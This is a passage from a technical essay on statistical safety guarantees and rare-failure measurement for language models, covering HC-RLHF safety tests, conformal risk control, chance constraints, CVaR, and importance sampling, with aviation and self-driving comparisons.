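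With δ = 10%, a batch of 128 responses and a safety test of 4,000, K is about 0.5. The training constraint therefore requires an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold. The safety test adds only about 0.02 standard deviations to the measured average, so a candidate that meets the training constraint on new prompts will pass easily.

After training, the candidate goes through the safety test. The cost model scores the candidate's responses to the prompts that the developer set aside, and the method computes the t bound from those scores. The method returns the candidate if the bound is low enough and "No Solution Found" if not.

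The main theorem is that HC-RLHF returns a violating model with probability at most δ. The proof is standard for a valid upper bound. A violating candidate can pass only if the bound is below its true expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof does not depend on pessimistic training, so the guarantee would hold even for a candidate chosen at random, though the method would then probably return "No Solution Found" almost every time.

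### Gaps in the theorem

The theorem assumes that the cost estimates follow a normal distribution. Chittepu and colleagues justify the t bound by the central limit theorem, which makes HC-RLHF what Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian. The normal approximation is probably much better for 4,000 scores on a continuous scale than for a few failures among thousands of zeros, but rare and very high costs could still invalidate it.

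They also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires a known range for the cost model's scores and gives a wider bound. If scores lay between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the Hoeffding bound would add 0.68 to the average cost of 4,000 responses at δ = 10%, compared with 0.10 for the t bound. The thresholds run from 0 to −12, so a developer could probably accept the extra 0.58.

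The printed safety test is also wrong unless τ = 0. The paper defines g as the expected cost minus τ, but the algorithm computes the bound from the costs alone and compares it with zero. If τ were −9, a model with an average cost of −5 would pass the printed test even though it exceeds the threshold by 4. Subtracting τ from each cost fixes the test and makes the proof work for every threshold.

A smaller problem is that the algorithm appears to take both the prompts and the responses from the set-aside data. The candidate model has to generate the responses itself, or the scores would measure some other model.

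Even with these corrections, the theorem applies only to a learned cost model's scores on prompts like those in the test. It does not cover harm the cost model misses or changes in what users ask.

### What the experiments show

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest, with τ = 0, δ = 10% and 1,000 training examples per run. They then measured each returned model's expected cost on a large held-out dataset, and none of the 30 violated the threshold.

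Zero failures in 30 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, barely below the promised 10%. One failure would have raised the bound to about 15%. The 30 training sets were random resamples of the same dataset, so the 9.5% bound applies to repeated draws from that dataset and may not hold for newly collected data.

More importantly, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. The experiment is therefore evidence that pessimistic training produces compliant models at this threshold, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the test catches models that violate it. Researchers could check this by running the test on candidates whose expected cost is slightly above the threshold and counting how many pass. This would require no new training after the first few models.

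A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test.

| Threshold τ | Safe RLHF model complies | HC-RLHF model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −4 | Yes | Yes |
| −7 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 | No | Yes |
| −12 | No | Yes |

Even if we treat the five HC-RLHF runs, one per threshold, as repeats of the same experiment, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The difference between the methods may also come entirely from the stricter training constraint. If so, a developer could get a similar result by training Safe RLHF with a lower threshold than the one the model must meet. Chittepu and colleagues would reply that the developer can't reliably know in advance how much lower to set it. The safety test at least checks whether the margin was large enough.

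The extra caution does not seem to have made the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama more helpful than the Safe RLHF version 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It judged the HC-RLHF version more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times. The remaining comparisons on each measure were ties.

### Trying again after a failed test

The theorem covers one candidate tested once, but a developer who gets "No Solution Found" after an expensive training run will probably change something and try again.

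Suppose she learns only that the model failed, trains another without looking at the test data, and repeats this until one passes. If every model is barely above the threshold, each passes with probability at most δ, so the probability that one of k models passes is at most kδ, even if all the tests use the same prompts. The probability is lower when the models tend to fail on the same prompts, because a later model will then probably fail the test if the earlier ones did.

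She can keep the total error within 5% by dividing that 5% among the attempts. The table assumes a threshold of 0.2% and a rule that allows no failures.

| Attempts | Largest possible error with δ = 5% each | Error if the results are independent | Harmless responses needed per test if δ is divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1,497 |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 1,843 |
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 2,301 |
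| 10 | 50% | 40% | 2,647 |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 2,993 |

Dividing δ among 20 attempts only doubles the number of prompts needed. The evaluator with 2,000 prompts could have planned for two attempts but not three, which would need 2,046. She has to decide on the number of attempts beforehand, or use shares of δ that shrink from one attempt to the next, as Tangri and Calliess do for successive updates of a controller.

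Dividing δ is not enough if the developer uses the failures to change the model. For example, a model with an unsafe rate of 0.3% might give six harmful responses to the 2,000 test prompts. If the developer trains it to refuse those six prompts and nothing else about it changes, it will probably pass the same test. But its unsafe rate across the millions of prompts users send is still about 0.3%. Because the test data have become training data, the probability of wrongly passing the model is close to 100% instead of 5%.

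Once a developer has studied her model's failures on a set of test prompts, only new prompts can give a valid test. New prompts make each test reliable on its own, whatever she learned from earlier failures, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of tests. To limit that chance across the whole series, she also needs to divide δ among the tests. An outside evaluator could reduce the need for new prompts by keeping the test prompts secret and reporting only whether the model passed.

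### Guarantees that hold during training

A Seldonian method may train thousands of models that violate the constraint before it returns a safe one. Those models are harmless if they are never used outside the computer, but they can cause harm when a robot learns by moving around a building or when intermediate versions of a language model answer real people. *Safe exploration* is the stricter requirement that every version the method actually runs must satisfy the constraint.

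One way to achieve this is to do the risky part in simulation. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) first train on many simulated tasks, where violations do no damage, to produce a collection of good policies and one cautious policy that is safe on all the tasks. On a new real task, the method starts safely and gradually refines its behaviour using mixtures of policies, each of which picks one policy at random at the start of each run.

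For example, if the cautious policy has an unsafe rate of 0.1% and a new one might have a rate of 1%, a mixture can use the new policy in one run out of nine and still average 0.2%. The guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires a single policy that is safe, by some margin, on every task that could arise. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment of squares.

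*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends safe exploration to RLHF. Its method learns from people's judgments without a reward model. At each step it makes slightly altered copies of the current model, and people compare the copies' responses with the current model's. Because people see the copies' responses, the copies must also meet the safety constraint.

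The method tracks the margin, the distance between the model's expected harm and the threshold. It adds a multiple of the margin's logarithm to the training objective. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training pushes the model away from the threshold. The true margin is unknown, so the method uses a lower confidence bound in its place and lets each update reduce the margin by at most half of that bound. For example, if the bound is 0.10 percentage points, the next update can reduce the margin by at most 0.05 percentage points.

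This works only if the estimates at each step are accurate, which they are with probability at least 1 − δ. Over T steps, every model and every altered copy therefore complies with probability at least 1 − Tδ. To keep the total probability of error within a chosen δ₀, the developer sets δ = δ₀/T at each step, just as she would divide the allowed error probability among repeated safety tests.

The guarantee requires many human judgments. Halving the tolerated shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the leading term of Chen and colleagues' formula for that number by 256. The method must also start from a model known to comply with some margin. A developer would presumably need a safety test to establish that, so safe exploration adds to such tests instead of replacing them.

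Chen and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-3B with simulated judges and three random seeds, adjusting only eight parameters over 300 steps. An older method of the same general kind as Safe RLHF violated the constraint at 43.5% of its steps. The new method's estimated margin was never negative, but it raised helpfulness from 2.39 to only 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the older method.

The smallest estimated margin was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so that estimate alone can't rule out a small violation. But it is probably just noise, because the margin settled near 0.17, and the lowest of several hundred noisy estimates would be close to 0.025 even if the true margin stayed at 0.17.

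However, Chen and colleagues used δ = 10% at each of the experiment's 300 steps, so the theorem's probability bound, 1 − 300 × 0.1 = −29, gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. To limit the total error probability to 10%, they would have needed δ ≈ 0.033% at each step.

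## Guarantees on averages, single prompts and the worst cases

The constraint μ ≤ τ limits an average over all prompts and responses. A developer can instead limit another quantity, such as the unsafe rate on each prompt or the mean cost of the worst responses. She can also change what the guarantee's probability refers to, which may be the test sample, the next prompt or the model's next answer to one prompt. Two guarantees with the same 0.2% figure can therefore allow very different behaviour.

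### What an average hides

Two models can both have an unsafe rate of 0.1% but fail in different ways. One fails on each prompt with probability 0.1%, while the other always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Both meet a threshold of 0.2%, and each has a 13.5% chance of answering 2,000 random prompts without a failure. A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish them.

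Users could tell the two models apart. Anyone who finds a failing prompt for the patchy model gets a harmful response every time they send it. With the even model, sending any one prompt 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful response. An evaluator who has found a failure can distinguish the models by running that prompt again.

Harm can also be concentrated in one kind of prompt. If questions about medicines make up 1% of traffic, a model can answer 20% of them harmfully and still have an overall unsafe rate of 0.2%. An overall limit of τ allows a rate of up to τ/s in a group with a share s of the traffic. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that act by filling in fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. About 12% of the fields in its data are destination fields, which determine where an action goes, so an overall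 limit of 1% would let attackers corrupt about 8% of them. In one of the paper's tests, a filter with an overall limit of 10% let through violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but these included every destination field that was under attack.

Graded harm scores have the same problem. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that limiting the mean score does not keep large failures rare enough to ignore. If scores run from 0 to 1 and their mean is at most 0.01, nearly 2% of responses can still score above 0.5.

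### Expected safety and critical safety

Peng and colleagues call a model *expected safe* if its average cost is at most zero, and *critically safe* if every response it gives to the prompts in the data has a cost of at most zero. Very harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average because their costs are negative. This can't happen when every cost is 0 or 1, but harm can still be concentrated in a few prompts.

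To fix this, they replace each cost C with max(C, 0). The costs of −10 and 5 in their example, which met the original constraint, become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 violates it. Since no cost is now negative, the average can be zero only if the model gives no harmful responses. During training, harmless responses are judged only on helpfulness, while harmful ones also incur a penalty whose weight, unlike in Safe RLHF, never falls.

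The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet the cost model rated 9.4% of its responses harmful. The new method reduced this to 3.9%, with an average cost of −13.85. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 49% of the Safe RLHF model's responses unsafe and 28% of the new model's. The stricter constraint helped, but neither model is critically safe. A random sample could not verify that a model is critically safe, because that requires the probability of a harmful response to be exactly zero.

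### Limits for each prompt

A *chance constraint* tolerates some failures but limits their probability for each input separately:

P(y is unsafe | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x

With ε = 0.2%, the even model satisfies this constraint and the patchy model does not. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to enforce it while the model is in use. The intended failures are hallucinations (fluent but false answers), though the method works for any failure that a program can detect:

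1. Generate an answer to the user's prompt and label it valid or invalid.
2. Update the share of invalid answers and a Hoeffding-type error margin, which is meant to hold at every sample size.
3. If the share plus the margin is at most ε, give the user one more, newly generated answer.
4. If the share minus the margin is above ε, refuse to answer.
5. Otherwise generate another answer, and refuse if the limit on attempts runs out.

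The probability now refers to the model's random answers to one prompt, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which prompts users send. But with an error probability of δ = 5%, a prompt that violates the limit can still get an answer up to 5% of the time.

Mohandas tried this on Llama 3.3 70B with ε = 40% and at most 40 attempts. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. But the reported numbers of attempts don't fit the method's formula, which requires at least 17 valid answers to accept a prompt and at least 7 invalid ones to reject it. The reported averages are 9.3 attempts for the easy questions and 6.1 for the hard ones. Either the experiment used another rule or the figures are wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence for the guarantee.

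A limit of 0.2% would be much harder to enforce, because the same formula would require about 840,000 valid answers in a row to a single prompt. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the exact binomial calculation reduces this to 1,497, but no chatbot can generate that many answers before each reply. Checking 2,000 prompts this way before release would take about three million answers.

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tune a safety-trained model for a new task under a "chance constraint", which limits the share of examples that get worse. At most 5% of a set of safety examples may deteriorate by more than a fixed amount, measured by the probability the model assigns to the safe answer. In one experiment, half of the new training data was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's share of harmful responses from 35% to 55%, while the constrained version ended at 34%.

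The constraint preserved the model's earlier level of safety, which was poor. It also applies only to one fixed set of 5,000 examples, with no confidence level for other prompts. Even on those examples, sampling noise can cause violations because the algorithm estimates the constraint from small batches.

### The mean of the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Suppose a steady shopping agent wastes $1 on every order, while an erratic one wastes nothing on 99% of orders and $100 on the rest. Both waste $1 per order on average, but over the worst 1% of orders, the mean is $1 for the steady agent and $100 for the erratic one. Only the steady agent would meet a CVaR limit of $10 for the worst 1%.

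Whether an agent meets the limit can depend on the fraction chosen. Over the worst 10% of orders, the erratic agent's mean falls to $10, which meets the limit. Once the fraction is large enough to include every costly outcome, CVaR equals the overall mean divided by the fraction. CVaR therefore adds little when responses are only safe or unsafe. For example, if 0.2% of all responses are unsafe, the worst 1% is always 20% unsafe.

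CVaR can still distinguish the even model from the patchy one if the developer ranks prompts instead of responses. Over the worst 0.1% of prompts, the even model has an unsafe rate of 0.1% and the patchy model has one of 100%. Measuring these rates would require many responses to each prompt, as a chance constraint does.

CVaR is also harder to estimate than a mean because it depends on fewer responses: the worst 1% of 2,000 is only 20. And because CVaR is never lower than the mean, the Bahadur–Savage theorem rules out a useful upper bound on CVaR when harm has no known maximum.

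Developers can still train against it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that optimises CVaR so that very safe responses can't compensate for rare, severely harmful ones. The paper's own method trains one model for a range of risk levels, so a developer can adjust the model's caution after training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The new model must not exceed any given score more often than a reference model does. This limits the mean, every quantile and every CVaR, but only relative to the reference model, so it is a weak requirement if that model is harmful.

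### Conformal risk control

Many systems have a setting that trades usefulness for safety, such as the strictness of a filter on a model's responses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing it. The developer collects n calibration examples, which are held-out cases used only to choose the setting, and picks the loosest setting at which

n/(n + 1) × c̄ + B/(n + 1) ≤ τ

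Here c̄ is the average cost on the calibration examples at that setting, and B is the largest possible cost. The rule treats the next, unseen example as though its cost were B. If the calibration examples and the next one come from the same distribution, the expected cost of the next one is at most τ.

The proof also requires that making the filter stricter never increases the loss on any example, and that the strictest setting is always safe enough. A filter that can block everything satisfies the second condition if blocking counts as harmless.

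For 2,000 examples with no failures and B = 1, the left-hand side is 1/2,001, or 0.05%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson bound for the same result is 0.15%. To see where the smaller number comes from, suppose a developer loosens a filter as far as she can without any of the 2,000 examples failing. The next prompt can fail only if it needs a stricter filter than all 2,000 did. Each of the 2,001 prompts is equally likely to need the strictest filter, so the probability that the next prompt does is 1/2,001.

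That probability is an average over calibration sets as well as over the next prompt. If the developer repeated the whole procedure with new examples, she would get a filter with a different true unsafe rate each time. Those rates would average 0.05%, the conformal value, and 95% of them would be below 0.15%, the confidence bound.

The difference matters when the developer chooses a filter to meet a threshold of 0.2%. The table covers the case where she can adjust the filter's strictness smoothly and the unfiltered model is well above the threshold.

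| Failures allowed among 2,000 examples | Average true unsafe rate | Calibration sets that give a rate above 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 43% |

Conformal risk control allows three failures, because (3 + 1)/2,001 is just under 0.2%. The average unsafe rate then stays within the threshold, but 43% of developers who followed this rule would deploy a filter that exceeds it. A developer who wants 95% confidence in her own filter can't allow any failures.

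The evaluator in the running example has not tuned anything. If she reported 0.05% as an upper confidence bound on her assistant's unsafe rate, the confidence level would be only about 63%, because a model with that rate has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses in 2,000.

Experiments with real data show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used their rule to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the share exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of that spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

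A developer can calibrate each group of prompts or fields separately, as Rahman and colleagues do, so that good results in a common group don't hide failures in a rare one. But with n examples in a group, the smallest limit the rule can meet without blocking everything is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.2% needs at least 499 examples in every group. Login credentials were so rare in Rahman and colleagues' data that the smallest possible limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore pooled the rarest groups, so the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole.

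### When a stricter setting can do more harm

Stricter settings don't always reduce the loss. Suppose a filter removes doubtful claims from medical answers, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Removing a true claim raises that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their rule can fail for losses of this kind, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

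Two later papers replace the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that leaving out one example barely changes the choice of setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the choice to a finite list of settings and adds a correction to the limit. Keeping the correction small requires a larger sample when the list is longer.

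*Conformal Policy Control* starts at the safest setting and loosens it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit. To apply this to whole models, it caps each action's probability under the new model at a multiple of its probability under an older, safe model, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the multiple is close to zero, nearly every action hits the cap, so the rescaled model is almost the same as the old one. Raising the multiple moves the rescaled model closer to the new one.

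The method guarantees an expected loss of at most τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε, where ε measures how much the cap can change when one calibration example changes. With τ = 0.2% and B = 1, an ε of 1% would add almost one percentage point, five times the threshold. The theorem also assumes exact weights for correcting the difference between the old and new models. Calculating these requires too much computation, so the experiments approximate them. The method kept risk within the limits set in those experiments, but these were limits such as 20%, where small errors matter much less.

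### A guarantee for the setting actually chosen

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method whose guarantee applies to the setting a developer chooses. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes the steps. For each setting, the developer assumes that the true risk is at or above the limit and computes a *p-value*, which bounds the probability of an average loss at least as low as the one she observed. She keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number she tested. The probability that she keeps any setting that violates the limit is then at most δ. This guarantee holds whether losses rise or fall as the filter gets stricter.

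For 2,000 responses, all harmless, and a threshold of 0.2%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.98, which is no evidence of safety, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.018. If the developer tests ten settings and divides δ = 5% equally among them, each setting needs 2,647 examples without a failure to pass. The number falls to 1,497 if she tests the settings in a fixed order and stops at the first that fails.

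The stronger guarantee makes the filter stricter. In the table above, Learn Then Test would choose the filter with no failures, whose average unsafe rate is a quarter of the threshold. That filter probably also blocks more harmless responses. In a test on medical answers, *Conformal Policy Control* kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, and often many more, while limiting the share of false ones. *MultiRisk* (2025) reports a similar advantage when limiting two harmfulness scores and a measure of uncertainty for Alpaca-7B.

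Which guarantee is better depends on how many times the developer will calibrate. A company that recalibrates thousands of filters may reasonably care about their average, because the many good ones offset a few bad ones. A regulator assessing one filter for one widely used assistant can't rely on such an average.

### How many answers a system must withhold

A filter can reduce the risk among the answers users receive, but only by withholding some. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the model's average risk is μ, and the system withholds a share w of its answers. The delivered answers must have an average risk of at most τ, and each withheld answer has a risk of at most 1. Therefore

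μ ≤ (1 − w)τ + w

and rearranging gives

w ≥ (μ − τ)/(1 − τ)

This minimum applies to any system that can only deliver or withhold answers, however much data its developer has. For a model with an unsafe rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.2%, the minimum is about 0.8% of answers, which a filter could reach only by withholding no harmless answers. A filter that catches 82% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones would also meet the threshold, but it would withhold 5.8% of all answers. If the filter were no better than chance, the delivered answers would be just as risky as before, and the developer could comply only by withholding everything.

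Kotte calculated the minimum for language models on ordinary tasks, where the risk is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, with the average error limited to 10%.

| Task | Average error, 3B model | Must withhold at least | Average error, 72B model | Must withhold at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
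| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Questions from web searches (NQ Open) | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Humanities exam questions (MMLU) | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |

Real systems can withhold far more than the minimum. In one run, the 14B model had an average error of 34% on the trivia questions, so it had to withhold at least 26.7% of its answers to meet the 10% limit, but it withheld 99%. With a 15% limit, it withheld 35%, compared with a minimum of 22%.

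The gap exists largely because confidence scores don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The best general-purpose score, which measures how often repeated answers agree, ranked a correct trivia answer above an incorrect one about 82% of the time. Scores based on the probabilities of individual words did so only about 60% of the time.

Better scores can close this gap, but they can't lower the minimum. To lower it, the developer has to reduce μ by improving the model, or let the system replace a bad answer with a better one instead of withholding it.

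## Measuring failures too rare to count

As a developer makes a model safer, its remaining failures become harder to measure. The evaluator whose assistant gave 2,000 harmless responses can be 95% confident that its unsafe rate is at most 0.15%, but doesn't know how far below that it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that if users send a million queries a day, a model with an unsafe rate of one in a million would give about one harmful response a day. A model with a rate of one in a billion would give one about every three years. Both models would almost certainly pass the 2,000-prompt test, so the test can't distinguish between them.

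Counting failures this rare takes millions of samples. Researchers have tried to use fewer by sampling from an altered model in which failures are common, or by extrapolating from failures that are easier to observe. These methods often give good estimates from about a thousand labelled responses, but they don't give a valid upper bound unless the evaluator makes an assumption that she can't check with her sample.

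### The cost of counting

Among n independent responses, the evaluator expects np failures. When p is small, the actual number varies by about √(np), so the standard error as a share of the rate itself is

√(np)/(np) = 1/√(np)

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the evaluator sees. She needs about 100 failures to get a standard error of 10% of the rate, which takes about 100/p responses if the rate is p. That is 50,000 responses for a rate of 0.2% and 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

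Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a threshold τ takes about 3/τ responses if none of them fail, by the rule of three. For a threshold of one in a million, that is three million responses. If each short answer costs a tenth of a cent to generate and judge, the test costs $3,000, which many developers could afford. Testing for a threshold of one in a billion would cost $3 million. For an AI agent whose tasks cost $10 each to run and check, even the one-in-a-million test would cost $30 million.

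### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that fails with probability 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight, or once in ten billion hours of operation on average, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The table shows the expected testing time before one failure.

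| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that the software meets its target rate, testers would need to run it without failure for about three times as long as it would take, on average, to see one failure at that rate.

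Butler and Finelli examined two proposals for shortening the wait. One relies on programs improving as programmers fix their faults. A *reliability growth model* is a curve fitted to the falling failure rate and used to predict the rate after the latest fix. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the fitted curve and found that the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But programmers can fix a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also depends on the curve keeping its shape across eleven orders of magnitude with no data.

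The other proposal was redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers would then have to measure only the one-in-a-million rate. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware parts that wear out, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

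Measuring joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still show no joint failures about 92% of the time. Testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

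Butler and Finelli argue more generally that researchers can check a statistical model of failure only where failures are common enough to observe. A model that is accurate at those failure rates may be wrong at much lower ones, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error. The same limitation applies to the recent methods for language models.

The test times in the table run to years because flight software has to be tested in roughly real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, but takes testers only a tenth of a second to run, would need just 16 days of testing. A chatbot that answers separate questions is closer to this case, since developers can run thousands of copies at once. Most of the effort then goes into labelling the answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it.

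### How far self-driving cars have driven

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
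| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (with 80% power) | 11 billion | About 500 years |

The 8.8 billion miles follows from the same 1/p rule. A 95% confidence interval of ±20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, and dividing 96 by the death rate per mile gives 8.8 billion miles. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

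Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That was about 50 million more than three months earlier, when Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million. The fleet has almost reached the smallest mileage in the table. But its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether those miles were free of fatal crashes. The total also includes miles driven on several software releases. At 50 million miles a quarter, reaching 8.8 billion would take another 43 years, though a growing fleet would reach it sooner.

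Less severe crashes are already common enough to compare. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The published numbers imply about 3 such crashes instead of 58. A 95% upper confidence bound based on 3 crashes is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that counted crashes more broadly and found 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles, so Waymo's rate is based on roughly 64 crashes and has a standard error of about 12%.

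Detecting a large difference also takes much less driving than detecting the 20% improvement in the table. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one safety researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. The researcher argues that nobody would put a car on the road without some earlier evidence that it was safe, and that test miles add to that evidence. But the researcher agrees that strong safety claims remain hard to prove, and that the confidence justified after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

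### Importance sampling

An evaluator of a language model can calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce a given response, an option that road testers mostly lack. *Importance sampling* uses this probability to estimate how often a rare failure occurs in the model, using responses from a different model in which that failure is common.

Let π be the model she wants to measure and q an altered version that gives harmful answers more often. She draws n responses to a prompt x from q and computes

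p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ | x)/q(yᵢ | x)] C(x, yᵢ)

The ratio in square brackets is the response's weight. If q produces a harmful response 20,000 times as often as π does, each appearance counts as 1/20,000 of a failure. In expectation, dividing by q(y | x) cancels the frequency with which q produces y, leaving the sum of π(y | x) C(x, y), the true unsafe rate on that prompt. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided q can produce every harmful response that π can.

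For example, suppose there are only two harmful responses to a prompt, A and B.

| Response | Probability under π | Probability under q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.000008 | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
| B (harmful) | 0.000002 | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| All others (harmless) | 0.99999 | 0.4 | Not needed |

The true unsafe rate is 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The evaluator draws 100 responses from q and gets A 38 times and B 22 times. Her estimate is (38 × 0.00002 + 22 × 0.00001)/100 = 0.0000098, with a relative standard error of about 9%. Counting failures from π directly would take more than ten million responses to reach the same precision.

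### What importance sampling found

The brute-force counts in *Estimating Tail Risks* show how much testing a single answer can miss. The table gives the share of the paper's 313 harmful requests that produced at least one harmful answer, first when each model gave only its most likely answer and then after 10,000 random answers.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
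| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Every request was harmful, so these rates do not show how often unsafe answers occur in ordinary use. A program judged the answers, and small judging errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that error alone would produce a "harmful" answer for 63% of requests.

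The researchers then made altered versions of the models that refused less often, and chose the version whose harmful answers best resembled those of the original. Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

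The method needs access to the model's weights. More seriously, the altered model may make some harmful responses common but leave others rare. Suppose the prompt in the earlier example has a third harmful response, C, with probability 0.00009 under π and 0.0001 under q. The true unsafe rate is now one in 10,000. But C is missing from 99% of samples of 100, and in those samples the evaluator still estimates about one in 100,000, ten times too low. She can't detect this from the standard error, which is calculated only from the responses she has seen. In the remaining 1% of samples, C usually appears once with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate jumps to about 0.9%, ninety times too high. The estimate is still unbiased because the errors cancel on average, but an evaluator who runs the method once will probably greatly underestimate the unsafe rate.

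*Estimating Tail Risks* mixes some of the original model into q at each token so that q can produce every response the original model can, as the formula requires. A sample of practical size could still miss important kinds of failure. With an equal mix at each of 100 tokens, a response's weight could in principle be as high as 2^100, or about 10^30.

Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one request. When another language model paraphrased the requests, without trying to get around the safety training, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% on one request about spreading prejudice. A developer therefore needs to know how the probability varies across the prompts users will send, including untested ones.

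### Forecasting the worst prompt

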